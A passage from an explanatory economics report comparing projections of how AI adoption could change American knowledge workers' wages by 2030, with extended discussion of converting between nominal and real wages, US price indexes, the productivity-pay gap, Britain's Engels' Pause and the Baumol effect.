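| Setting changed from the substantial scenario | Wage if everyone who needs to move has moved | Knowledge workers' wage if nobody can move |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.9% | −8% |
| AI involved in 4% of all work, not 12% | +0.7% | −2% |
| AI involved in 30% of all work | +4.2% | −26% |
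| Gain per instance of 0.30, not 0.45 | +0.3% | −9% |
| Gain per instance of 0.80 | +5.3% | −6% |
| AI works alone in half of its uses, not three-quarters | +2.8% | −5% |
| AI works alone in nine-tenths of its uses | +1.4% | −10% |
| One new task for every two automated, not four | +3.1% | −4% |
| No new tasks | +0.7% | −13% |

A larger gain per instance helps workers in both columns, and more automation or fewer new tasks hurts them in both. Wider use raises everyone's eventual wage but makes the interim much worse for people who can't leave knowledge work. Anyone who concludes from the recent record that AI will spread faster than in the substantial scenario should therefore expect these workers' pay to fall further before it rises higher. In practice, employers would lay some of them off instead of cutting pay by the full amount.

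### What American adults expect

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Korinek and colleagues from August 11 to 23, 2026. It asked when AI will be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It also asked how much people will use AI for the work it can do, how much time AI saves, whether it will work alone and how long a displaced worker will need to find a job in a new occupation.

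The median answers rated AI's abilities higher than the substantial scenario does. People expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the economists convert to 44 percent of the country's work. They expected employers to use AI for 40 percent of what it can do, and expected it to cut the time for a suitable task by a third. They also expected it to work alone only about half the time, which favors workers. Opinions varied a lot, with about 30 percent expecting AI to save no time even on a suitable task and 49 percent expecting it to at least halve the time.

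From these answers, the model calculated a median wage for knowledge workers 0.6 percent above the no-AI path. That figure is weaker evidence of public opinion on pay than it looks, because nobody in the survey forecast a wage. The economists supplied the number of new tasks, the supply of capital, the speed of hiring and the pace at which employers adjust pay, all from the substantial scenario. The result also comes from only 3,259 people, because Morning Consult asked some respondents about 2027 instead of 2030 and many others skipped a question or weren't sure.

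The survey's answers about AI's abilities also depended on how the question was asked. When asked about a list of eight tasks, the median knowledge worker expected AI to manage 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own jobs, the same group said 27 percent of their working hours. Putting 27 percent into the model would give a reach of about 17 percent of the country's work, below even the modest scenario. Korinek and colleagues note that people often expect new technology to change other people's work more than their own.

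### Small effects

Korinek and colleagues place their modest scenario close to the estimates of Daron Acemoglu and the OECD. The substantial scenario matches 2023 forecasts by banks and consulting firms that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The extreme scenario goes far beyond all of these.

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) is the best-known argument for small effects. He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Even if workers received the whole gain, the average wage would rise only about 1.1 percent (0.66 ÷ 0.6). He puts the labor cost saved on an automated task at 27 percent, or 0.31 in logarithms, almost the same as in Anthropic's modest scenario. But the total is small because he expects employers to use AI profitably for only about one-twentieth of work within the decade.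 If Todd is right about the pace of use, that assumption is the one most likely to be wrong, though not every AI-assisted task saves 27 percent.

### A large rise, or none

Lukas Althoff's optimism about pay rests on a model he built with Hugo Reichardt in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (2026). In the model, workers differ in five skills, choose occupations and learn on the job. AI can speed up a task, take it over or make it easier for less skilled people. Althoff and Reichardt asked language models to rate what AI will be able to do to each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress.

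With moderate progress, the average wage rises by 27.6 percent. AI that speeds people up adds 22 percent and automation adds 8. Making tasks easier lowers the average by about 3 percent, because people learn less from easier work, but it is the main reason pay becomes more equal. The highest earners gain almost nothing, and the ratio between a wage near the top (the 90th percentile) and one near the bottom (the 10th) falls by 24 percent. That ratio falls by 13 percent with slow progress and 33 percent with rapid progress.

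Pay can stay flat in particular knowledge jobs even with an average rise of this size. Business operations specialists, a group that includes management consultants, get flat wages and lose 3 percent of their jobs. Doctors and similar health professionals get raises of 27 percent, and their numbers grow by 11 percent. Total pay falls in office work and in business and finance.

The 27.6 percent also assumes that everyone uses AI and that doing so costs nothing. When Althoff and Reichardt add a cost for training and reorganization, the average wage rises by only 0.3 percent. They infer this cost, between 22 and 28 percent of a worker's output, from surveys of who used AI at work in 2024. Their method counts every reason for not using AI, such as a cautious employer, as lost output, and they expect the cost to fall as the technology matures. The 0.3 percent is therefore probably too low, but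 it shows how much the projection depends on one assumption. An earlier draft projected a rise of 21 percent, as Fox Business' *AI raises average wages by 21% and substantially reduces' wage inequality* reported.

### What economists forecast

Althoff and Reichardt check their result against a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked economists, AI experts and the public about growth. Economists expected moderate AI progress to raise annual growth from 2.4 to 2.9 percent. Althoff and Reichardt calculate that this adds 23.4 percentage points of growth by 2050, which they call close to their own 27.6 percent.

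The two figures have different baselines. After 25 years, an economy growing at 2.9 percent a year is 2.04 times its starting size, and one growing at 2.4 percent is 1.81 times. The difference is 23 percent of the starting economy but only 13 percent of the 2050 economy without AI. The 27.6 percent wage gain is also measured against 2050 without AI, so economists expect about half as much as the model produces. For 2030, the survey's forecasts of the increase in output range from 1.1 to 3.3 percent. Even the highest is less than half of the 8.3 percent in Anthropic's substantial scenario. Todd's record of forecasts is a reason to distrust low estimates of AI's abilities, but forecasters have done better on its economic effects.

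### A rise, then a fall

Wages could also rise for years and then drop. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which needs someone present. Teaching a class, operating on a patient and arguing in court count as physical, although Anthropic's grouping treats them as knowledge work. In their model, about 30 percent of workers start in physical jobs, and others move to physical tasks as AI takes over intelligence tasks.

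Everyone in this model earns the same wage because workers move freely. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the wage, and crowds people into physical jobs, which lowers it. In their baseline the net result is roughly

change in the wage ≈ 1.67 × (growth of output − growth of the share of workers in physical jobs)

Suppose the physical share rises from 30 to 33 percent, an increase of a tenth. If automation raises output by 12 percent, the wage rises by about 3 percent. If it raises output by only 7 percent, the wage falls by 4 to 5 percent. In the baseline simulation, the gain in output outweighs crowding at first, but crowding outweighs it later.

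This curve is an illustration, and Kording writes in *Intelligence saturation* that it "isn't a prediction". He and Marinescu set two of the parameters "to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory". They also keep the amount of machinery and buildings fixed, so people who move into physical jobs have less equipment each. Under other settings, the fall comes later or disappears. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation of intelligence work and then level off. Even so, rising pay in the early years of automation wouldn't rule out a later fall. Kording and Marinescu suggest that computers had already automated roughly 14 percent of intelligence tasks by 2018.

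### When AI can do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) looks further ahead, to AI that can perform every task people can. (Anton Korinek is also the lead economist on Anthropic's paper.) It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes AI automates the simpler ones first. Wages depend on how fast automation, which pushes people into fewer tasks, proceeds relative to investment in new capital, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever. If there is a most complex task and AI reaches it, wages collapse, because people then compete with machines for every task. Wages can start falling before then if automation outpaces investment.

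Pascual Restrepo reached a less drastic result in 2025 for an economy where computing power can do all the work that growth depends on. People may keep some jobs that growth doesn't depend on. Their pay settles at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, while labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. Pay could then be flat but higher than it is today, if replacing a person took a lot of expensive computing. Neither result is much help in projecting pay in 2030, because even in Anthropic's extreme scenario AI is involved in less than a third of all work by then.

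### The projections side by side

| Projection | Horizon | Workers | Wage result | Baseline | Nominal or real, and price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios | Start of 2030 | US knowledge workers | +0.4%, −0.3%, −11.5% | No-AI path | Real, in units of what the economy produces |
| Adults' answers in the same model | Start of 2030 | US knowledge workers | +0.6% (middle half −2% to +7%) | No-AI path | Real, same units |
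| Acemoglu | Ten years | All US workers | At most about +1.1%, worked out from his productivity figure | No-AI path | Real, no index |
| Althoff and Reichardt | Long run, undated | All US workers | +27.6%, or +0.3% with adoption costs | Same economy without AI | Real, from wage data in 2013 dollars |
| Kording and Marinescu | Undated, by share of tasks automated | All workers | Rises, then falls | Same economy with less automation | Real, in units of output |
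| Korinek and Suh | Until AI can do every task | All workers | Rises if hard tasks remain, otherwise collapses | Wages earlier on the same path | Real, in units of output |
| Restrepo | Long run, undated | All workers | Settles at the cost of equivalent computing power | None | Real, in units of output |

Only Anthropic's model gives a figure for knowledge workers as a group at a specific date, so none of the rival projections directly confirms or contradicts "flat" wages. None of the results is in nominal terms, and none uses a price index of what households buy.

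Much of the apparent disagreement between the projections comes from their different time horizons. If the 27.6 percent rise were spread evenly over the years to 2050, it would add about 1 percent a year. Average pay at the start of 2030 would then be about 3.5 percent above the no-AI path, compared with 2.1 percent in Anthropic's substantial scenario. With adoption costs included, it would be almost exactly the same as on the no-AI path. The models that predict a collapse in pay differ from these mainly in how much work they leave for people, and they don't give a date for the collapse.

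## Converting between nominal and real wages

All the projections compared so far give real wages, and most measure pay in units of the economy's output. Readers have to add inflation back in to compare a projection with a payslip. If they want to know what the pay would buy in the shops, they also have to replace the output price index with a consumer price index. The arithmetic is simple, but the official indexes differ enough that the same salary can look flat by one and 10 percent higher by another.

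### Does the projection include inflation?

A paper may leave out inflation without mentioning it, in which case the equations will show the omission. Korinek and colleagues fix the price of their economy's one final product at 1 in every year, making it the numeraire, the unit in which everything else is priced. Their model therefore has no inflation, and a wage that rises from 1.00 to 1.06 buys 6 percent more of the product. Figures in a stated year's dollars also leave out inflation. Anthropic gives GDP for 2030 in 2025 prices, so that figure excludes any price rises after 2025.

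When a news article gives neither clue, growth rates can help show whether its figures are real or nominal. In January, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, forecast that GDP would grow in 2027 by 1.8 percent in real terms and 4.1 percent in nominal terms (CBO 2026). Growth of about 2 percent in an ordinary year is therefore real, while growth of about 4 percent is nominal. The no-AI economy in Anthropic's model grows by 2 percent a year, which matches the real rate.

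To convert a growth rate from nominal to real, divide:

real growth = (1 + nominal growth) ÷ (1 + inflation) − 1

If pay rises 3.57 percent and prices rise 2.40 percent, real pay rises 1.14 percent (1.0357 ÷ 1.0240 = 1.0114). Subtracting gives 1.17 percent, which is close enough for a single year of low inflation.

The worst mistake is to subtract inflation twice. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, knowledge workers' real pay grows by about 1.6 percent a year. A reader who mistakes that for nominal growth and subtracts 2.5 percent inflation will wrongly conclude that real pay falls by about 0.9 percent a year.

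### The main American price indexes

The US government publishes several price indexes, and each has its own basket and its own users.

| Index | What it covers | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| CPI-U (consumer price index for all urban consumers) | What urban households pay for themselves | News reports on inflation, inflation-linked government bonds |
| CPI-W (the version for urban wage earners and clerical workers) | The same items, weighted by the spending of wage earners' and clerical workers' households | Social Security, for the yearly increase in benefits |
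| Chained CPI-U | The same items as the CPI-U, with a formula that allows for switching between them | The tax authorities, for income-tax brackets |
| PCE price index (personal consumption expenditures) | All consumer spending, including health care that employers and the government pay for | The Federal Reserve, for its 2 percent inflation target |
| GDP deflator | Everything produced in the country, including machines, buildings and government services, but no imports | Statisticians, to convert GDP from nominal to real |
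| Business-sector output deflator | What businesses produce, leaving out government, nonprofit institutions and households | The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for its figures on business productivity |

The two main consumer price indexes rise at almost the same rate, but the chained CPI-U and the PCE index rise more slowly. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) gives average annual increases from early 2000 to late 2023 of 2.53 percent for the CPI-W, 2.52 percent for the CPI-U, 2.25 percent for the chained CPI-U and 2.15 percent for the PCE index.

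Most of the difference between the CPI-U and its chained version comes from the formula. Suppose a household spends $50 a month on beef and $50 on chicken, and beef goes up 20 percent. The old basket now costs $110, so an index with fixed weights rises by 10 percent. If the household switches to more chicken and beef falls to 40 percent of its meat spending, a chained index, which averages the shares before and after, rises by about 8.5 percent. The CPI-U allows for some switching within narrow categories, but not between broad ones. From 2000 to 2023 it rose 0.28 percentage points a year faster than its chained version. The gap was 0.8 points in 2000 and slightly negative in 2008 and 2020.

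Comparisons over several decades can also mislead, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has corrected errors in the consumer price index without revising the old figures. The published CPI-W rose by 3.89 percent a year from 1969 to 2019. When the Social Security Administration's actuaries recalculated it with something close to today's methods, they got 3.62 percent. Pay that only kept up with the published index for those 50 years would have gained about 14 percent relative to the recalculated one. The Bureau's own recalculated series, the CPI-U-RS, goes back to 1978 and is the better choice for long comparisons.

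The gaps between price indexes also change from year to year, especially when inflation is high. In 2022 the CPI-W rose by 8.46 percent and the GDP deflator by 7.13 percent, according to the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*. An 8 percent raise that year was therefore a real pay cut measured by the CPI-W but a real raise measured by the deflator. In 2025 the order reversed, with estimated increases of 2.59 percent for the CPI-W and 2.85 percent for the deflator.

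### Producer wages and consumer wages

An employer compares a wage with the price of what the worker makes, while the worker compares it with the price of what she buys. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour making chairs that sell for $60. Ten years later she earns $33, chairs still sell for $60, and her rent and groceries cost 10 percent more. Her hourly wage has risen 10 percent for her employer, from the value of 0.50 chairs to 0.55, but she can buy only what she could before.

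The producer wage, which is pay divided by the price of what workers make, matters to employers deciding whether to hire. The consumer wage, which is pay divided by the price of what workers buy, matters for employees' living standards. For the whole economy, economists usually calculate the producer wage with the GDP deflator or the business-sector deflator, and the consumer wage with a CPI or the PCE index.

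A salary of $50,000 in 1999 that rose by 2.59 percent a year, the same pace as the CPI-W, would have reached about $94,800 in 2024. Adjusted by that index, it would not have grown at all over the 25 years.

| Price index | Rise in prices, 1999–2024 | The 2024 salary in 1999 dollars | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI-W | 90% | $50,000 | None |
| GDP deflator | 77% | $53,700 | +7% |
| PCE price index | 72% | $55,100 | +10% |

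Much of the gap people describe between producer and consumer prices comes from two different ways of calculating an average. The usual explanation for why consumer wages lag behind producer wages is that the things workers buy get more expensive relative to the things they make. The table shows that lag for the CPI-W but the reverse for the PCE index, which is also a consumer index.

The Social Security Administration's actuaries similarly expect the GDP deflator to rise 0.35 percentage points a year more slowly than the CPI-W in the long run. They attribute 0.30 points of that gap to the difference in formulas and 0.05 to the difference in coverage. The coverage effect is small because two large differences nearly cancel. Investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods. Equipment overall cost slightly less in 2019 than in 1979 because computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell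 by about 11 percent a year. Government services get more expensive relative to consumer goods because statisticians price civil servants' work by their pay, which rises faster than most prices. The actuaries assume yearly price increases of 2.1 percent for consumption, 1.12 percent for investment and 2.78 percent for government, which average 2.05 percent across everything the country produces.

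The business-sector deflator leaves government out, so it tends to rise more slowly than the GDP deflator. A producer wage calculated with it grows faster, which matters in the argument over productivity and pay.

### Anthropic's wage in consumer prices

Korinek and colleagues' model has one product, used for consumption, investment and research, so the price of bread relative to servers never changes. The wage in the model is therefore a producer wage, and the closest official price index is the GDP deflator.

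Turning the model's wage into a consumer wage takes one more division, by the rise in consumer prices relative to output prices. The Trustees expect the CPI-W to rise 0.13 points less than the deflator in 2026, 0.45 points more in 2027 and 0.35 points more each year after that. Consumer prices would therefore rise about 1.1 percent more than output prices from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. The model's wage also seems to include benefits such as employers' health insurance contributions, because labor's 60 percent share of income in the model is close to American workers' share when benefits are counted. Benefits have tended to grow faster than wages, and the Trustees expect this to reduce wage growth by about 0.1 points a year.

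| Pay of knowledge workers, mid-2026 to the start of 2030 | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| In units of output, as in the model | +5.7% | −6.2% |
| In consumer prices (CPI-W) | +4.5% | −7.2% |
| In consumer prices, without benefits | +4.2% | −7.5% |

The raise in the substantial scenario shrinks by about a quarter. With the PCE index instead, which the actuaries expect to rise only 0.05 percentage points a year faster than the deflator, the raise is still about 5.5 percent before the adjustment for benefits. All of these figures assume that AI doesn't change the relation between the indexes, but it could do so by making some products much cheaper than others.

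Converting the model's real wages back to dollars requires the index the model implies, the deflator. If the CPI-W rises by 2.4 percent a year and the deflator by correspondingly less, the $100,000 salary from the first section reaches about $113,600 at the start of 2030 in the substantial scenario, which buys what $104,500 bought in mid-2026. Using the CPI-W instead would give $114,800 in pay and $105,700 in purchasing power, both $1,200 too high.

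### A full conversion by the Social Security Trustees

Social Security collects a share of nominal wages and pays benefits that rise with the CPI-W, so the Trustees have to do the whole conversion every year to project how fast wages will grow relative to consumer prices. Until 2022 they subtracted inflation from wage growth and called the result the "real wage differential." They now divide, as in the formula above, and call the result the real growth rate of the average covered wage, meaning the average wage in jobs that pay into Social Security.

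Their middle projection for 2035 to 2100 starts from productivity and takes these steps:

| Step | Change per year | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour worked | +1.63% | 1.63% |
| Hours worked per week | −0.05% | 1.58% |
| Labor's share of GDP | 0.00% | 1.58% |
| Share of labor's pay that arrives as earnings, not benefits | −0.09% | 1.49% |
| Convert to dollars with the GDP deflator | +2.05% | 3.57% |
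| Divide by consumer prices (CPI-W) | −2.40% | 1.14% |

The starting rate of 1.63 percent is based on past productivity growth. Productivity in nonfarm businesses grew by 1.88 percent a year over the six business cycles from 1969 to 2019, which the Trustees round up to 2 percent. They assume no productivity growth in government and nonprofit institutions, because statisticians define the output of those sectors by its cost. Averaging the sectors gives 1.63 percent.

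The 0.05 reflects slightly shorter workweeks, which reduce weekly earnings. The 0.09 is mainly due to health insurance. Employer-sponsored coverage grew from 1.7 percent of labor's pay in 1969 to 7.1 percent in 2009 and has since leveled off, so the Trustees expect it to slow wage growth less than in the past. They hold labor's share of GDP constant because they expect the shares of labor and capital to stabilize in the long run.

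The result so far, 1.49 percent, is growth in the producer wage. The last two rows convert it to nominal terms with one price index and back to real terms with the other, which lowers it by 0.35 percentage points. The Trustees and their actuaries use opposite signs for this "price differential", so it appears as 0.35 in the report and −0.35 in the supporting memorandum. Someone who combines the two documents could easily add it instead of subtracting it.

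After ten years on these assumptions, output per hour would be 17.5 percent higher and the average real wage 12 percent higher. On a chart, the gap would look as if employers were keeping more of the income, although labor's share wouldn't have changed. About 70 percent of the gap would come from differences between the price indexes.

Forecasters also disagree on how large that price gap will be. In projections for the 2030s to the 2050s, S&P Global expects 0.02 percentage points a year, CBO 0.24 and Moody's Analytics 0.48. Putting S&P's figure into the Trustees' table gives real wage growth of about 1.5 percent a year, and Moody's gives about 1.0 percent. Workers' output and their wages relative to output prices would be the same in both cases.

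### The years to 2035, and AI

The 1.14 percent doesn't apply to the period Anthropic's scenarios cover. From 2025 to 2035 the Trustees expect the average covered wage to grow by 1.76 percent a year in real terms, which is faster than the 1.67 percent in Anthropic's no-AI path.

Most of that extra growth comes from the Trustees' assumption that labor's share of GDP, counting benefits and the income of the self-employed, will recover from an estimated 58.0 percent in 2025 to 61.2 percent by 2035. This recovery adds about 0.54 percentage points a year to wage growth. Without it, real wages would grow by about 1.2 percent a year. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, labor's share instead falls from 60 to 56.1 percent by 2030.

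The Trustees make no separate allowance for AI. Their actuaries write that economists increasingly regard it as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, but disagree on how much it will add to productivity and for how long. The actuaries suggest that AI would help lift productivity growth from its slow pace of 2007 to 2019 to the long-run average they already assume. The 1.63 percent therefore includes some benefit from AI, which makes it a poor stand-in for an economy without AI.

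Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, still considers the Trustees optimistic. They raised their projection of average productivity growth for 2025 to 2035 by 0.05 percentage points, to 1.62 percent a year, though they took no position in their own memorandum on whether growth would pick up. She finds the case for the change unpersuasive and notes that CBO expects 1.3 percent a year over nearly the same period. Faster productivity growth makes Social Security's finances look better, so the Trustees' projection is worth checking against another forecast.

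### What the Budget Office expects

CBO forecasts both wages and prices, so a reader can calculate real wage growth under each price index. It measures wages with the Employment Cost Index for the wages and salaries of private-sector workers.

| Change over the year to the fourth quarter | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal wages | 3.5% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Real wages, using the CPI-U | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
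| Real wages, using the PCE index | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Real wages, using the GDP deflator | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The deflator row uses the inflation implied by CBO's nominal and real GDP. In every row, real wages grow roughly half as fast as in Anthropic's no-AI path. Part of the difference comes from how wages are measured. The Employment Cost Index leaves out the growth in average pay that comes from people moving into better-paid occupations, while Anthropic's wage is an average over everyone in a group.

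Suppose that without AI, knowledge workers' pay followed CBO's wage and CPI-U forecasts, with the 2028 rates also used for 2029. Pay 0.3 percent below that path would be about 2.4 percent higher at the start of 2030 than in mid-2026, instead of 5.7 percent higher.

The gap between the indexes keeps growing after 2028. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects inflation of 2.3 percent a year by the CPI-U and 2.0 percent by the PCE index from 2031 to 2036. CBO also projects that wages and salaries will stay at about 42 percent of GDP throughout, without the recovery in labor's share that the Trustees assume or the fall in Anthropic's scenarios.

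CBO's wage forecast is close to a no-AI path because AI plays a small part in it. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as businesses adopt generative AI, but an aging population and slow growth in the labor supply work against it. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, CBO puts the boost from AI at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. That would add up to about 0.4 percent by the start of 2030, compared with GDP gains of 1.6 percent in Anthropic's modest scenario and 8.3 percent in its substantial one.

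CBO finished these figures in early December 2025, and they are uncertain. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (CBO, 2026) gives a two-thirds chance that PCE inflation in 2026 will be between 1.7 and 3.7 percent. If nominal wages grew by 3.5 percent, inflation in that range would leave real wages anywhere from 1.8 percent higher to 0.2 percent lower. That range is much wider than the difference the choice of index makes in one year. But forecast errors can go either way from year to year, while the CPI usually rises faster than the PCE index, so the choice of index makes a difference of about 3 percent over a decade.

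### The gap between productivity and pay

The same measurement choices lie behind a long argument over whether American workers still share in productivity growth. The Social Security Administration's actuaries split the gap between productivity and average pay into its parts. Their figures, in percent a year, show how much of it comes from prices:

| | 1973–2019 | 1990–2001 | 1999–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
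| Output per hour | 1.52 | 1.84 | 1.66 |
| Change in labor's share of GDP | −0.16 | +0.43 | −0.34 |
| Growth of benefits relative to earnings | −0.13 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Change in weekly hours | −0.14 | +0.17 | −0.22 |
| GDP deflator against the CPI-W | −0.25 | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| Real weekly earnings | 0.84 | 2.12 | 0.81 |

From 1973 to 2019, earnings grew 0.67 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity. The largest part of that gap, more than a third, came from using different price indexes to adjust earnings and productivity for inflation. About a quarter, 0.16 points, came from a falling labor share, a shift of income to the owners of capital. From 1999 to 2024, the gap was larger, and the falling labor share accounts for about 40 percent of it. In the 1990s, labor's share rose so much that earnings outgrew productivity despite the difference in price indexes.

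Martin Feldstein argued in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008) that measurement error explained most of the apparent gap between productivity and wage growth. Economists had been comparing output, deflated with output prices, to wages without benefits, deflated with consumer prices. When he added benefits and used the output price index of the nonfarm business sector for both, he found that productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1970 to 2006 and hourly compensation by 1.7 percent. He used output prices because the theory he was testing ties pay to the value of what a worker produces, which the employer measures by its selling price.

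Harvard economist Robert Lawrence did a similar analysis in *Does Productivity Still Determine Worker Compensation?* (2016). He counted benefits, included all workers, adjusted pay for inflation using output prices, and subtracted the output that goes to replacing worn-out equipment. On these measures, pay roughly kept up with productivity until about 2000, then fell behind because labor's share of income declined. This agrees with the actuaries' figures, in which the labor share matters much more after 1999.

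EPI economists Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel accept that prices explain part of the gap, but they measure a different worker's pay. *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015) compares productivity with the pay of the median worker, who earns more than half of all workers and less than the other half. From 1973 to 2014, productivity, after subtracting the value of worn-out equipment, grew by 1.33 percent a year, while the median worker's hourly pay and benefits grew by 0.20 percent a year. Bivens and Mishel attribute over two-thirds of this gap to rising inequality, including labor's falling share of income, and the rest to consumer prices rising faster than output prices.

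Feldstein and EPI can therefore both be right, because they measured different things. Feldstein's figures show that employers paid workers as a whole nearly in line with what they produced. EPI's show that a typical employee gained very little purchasing power. People on both sides have quoted these results as if they measured the same thing. Changing the price index can't close the gap between average and median pay, because the same index applies to both.

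In *Productivity and Pay* (2017), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers tried to get around the problem by testing whether pay grows faster when productivity does, instead of whether the two had drifted apart. From 1973 to 2016, one extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.7 to 1 extra point of growth in both average and median compensation, and with 0.4 to 0.7 points for production and nonsupervisory workers. A steady drift between two price indexes barely affects this test because it lowers measured pay growth by about the same amount every year. The results suggest that productivity still raised pay while other forces held it down. But AI did almost none of the work in those decades, so the results can't show whether productivity gains that come mostly from automating office tasks would raise pay as much.

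Anthropic's scenarios use the same price for output and wages, so the gap between 8.3 percent more output and 2.1 percent higher average pay comes from labor's falling share rather than a price effect. Anyone who later checks the model by comparing official GDP growth with pay deflated by the CPI will find an additional gap of roughly a third of a percentage point a year, caused by the different price indexes and not by AI.

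### British wages from 1780 to 1850

The British Industrial Revolution is the classic case of output growing while pay barely rose, and measuring it also depends on a price index. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by about 12 percent. Robert Allen named the episode in *Engels' Pause* (2009), after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. Economists now cite it as a precedent for AI.

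The 12 percent comes from Charles Feinstein, whose *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) combined new estimates of earnings in many occupations with a new cost-of-living index. He concluded that the average working-class standard of living improved by less than 15 percent from the 1780s to the 1850s, after allowing for unemployment and the number of children each family had to support. Gregory Clark, in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (2005), used the wages of building workers and his own price index, and found that real wages grew much faster.

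Allen compared them in *Pessimism Preserved* (2007). The two series of money wages were similar, and most of the disagreement came from the cost-of-living indices. Historians have to build these indices from institutional accounts, scattered market prices and a few surveys of family budgets. They must decide how much a poor family spent on bread, rent and clothing, and which surviving price best represents what that family paid.

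The weight given to each good in a price index can change the real wage considerably, as a made-up example shows. Suppose money wages rose by 40 percent while the price of food and rent rose by 30 percent and the price of clothing halved as mills mechanized. If clothing takes 10 percent of a family's budget, its cost of living rises by 22 percent and its real wage by 15 percent. If clothing takes 25 percent, the cost of living rises by only 10 percent and the real wage by 27 percent.

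Allen built a price index from what he judged to be the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's, and his results were closer to Feinstein's, with little growth in real wages until well into the nineteenth century. Clark's prices would make this pause considerably milder. The evidence for a pause is therefore better than the evidence against it, but estimates of its depth depend on what historians believe a working family bought two hundred years ago.

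## Allowing for AI's own effect on prices

AI could change prices unevenly, as mechanized mills did in industrial Britain. It could make some services cheaper and others more expensive, improve products that people buy for the same price or use for free, and add to demand for the electricity and computer chips that households also buy. A projection that ignores these changes can be misleading even if it adjusts wages for inflation with the right index.

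### Why services that AI can't perform get dearer

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol explained why services such as teaching and live music keep getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Suppose a factory worker makes ten mugs an hour, a barber gives two haircuts an hour, and both earn $20 an hour. New machines then let the factory worker make 20 mugs an hour. Rival factories bid her pay up to $40, and a mug still costs $2 in wages. Barbershops have to pay about $40 as well, or their barbers will leave for the factories. A haircut then costs about $20 in wages instead of $10, although the barber works no faster. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

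Everyone got the raise in this example, so nobody is worse off. An hour's pay buys twice as many mugs as before and still buys two haircuts.

In Anthropic's substantial scenario, electricians and care aides earn 5.9 percent more by 2030 than they would have without AI, because employers outside knowledge work are short of staff, while knowledge workers earn 0.3 percent less. Both groups earn about the same in the model in mid-2026, so an hour of a knowledge worker's pay buys an hour of an electrician's time. In 2030 it buys about 56 minutes (0.997 ÷ 1.059 = 0.94), or about 40 minutes in the extreme scenario. So even when knowledge workers' pay stays close to its no-AI path, it buys less of other people's time than before.

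The model's real wages hide this, because every household buys the same single product. But the figures that Korinek and colleagues give for wages, the return on capital and the savings from AI are enough to work out roughly what happens to the costs of the tasks underneath:

| Cost relative to the average price, start of 2030, compared with no AI | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Work in other occupations | +5.9% | +33.6% |
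| Knowledge work, averaged over all its tasks | about −7% | about −30% |
| Work that machines and buildings already did before AI | +4.6% | about +16% |

Suppose a household shifts $10 of every $100 it spends from the average basket to paying for the time of people outside knowledge work. The prices it pays are about 0.6 percent higher than average in the substantial scenario (0.10 × 5.9) and about 3.4 percent higher in the extreme one (0.10 × 33.6). If the $10 comes entirely out of things that knowledge workers produce, the differences are about 1.3 and 6 percent. In the first case, a knowledge worker's real raise between mid-2026 and 2030 shrinks from 5.7 to about 5.1 percent in the substantial scenario, and the real loss in the extreme scenario grows from 6.2 to about 9.3 percent.

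These figures apply only to the labor part of a bill. If half of a plumbing bill pays for the plumber's time, a household has to put $20 of every $100 it spends toward such services to buy $10 of labor.

Teachers, nurses and musicians, who are among Baumol's own examples, count as cognitive workers in Anthropic's grouping, so the model keeps the cost of an hour of teaching roughly flat in the substantial scenario instead of letting it rise. That would be wrong if schools have to compete for people who could earn more elsewhere, or if AI turns out to help little with teaching young children. Families with children in private school or relatives in nursing homes could then face larger price rises than the table implies.

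### What has happened to these prices so far

Some in-person work did become more expensive in 2026, though mainly because companies building data centers were bidding for workers. In July, several members of the committee that sets American interest rates reported notable raises for electricians, machinists and engineers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Prices of services other than housing also rose faster than a year earlier, but the minutes don't attribute that to AI.

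There is much less evidence that AI has made knowledge services cheaper. Some Fed officials listed software among the consumer items whose prices were under pressure to rise, even though AI now writes so much of it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that the better a machine is at a task, the further it drives down the price, and gives the example of multiplication, which a smartphone does for almost nothing. That is true of individual tasks, but households buy whole services. The price of a tax return covers the arithmetic and also the preparer's office, her liability insurance and the time she spends asking about missing receipts.

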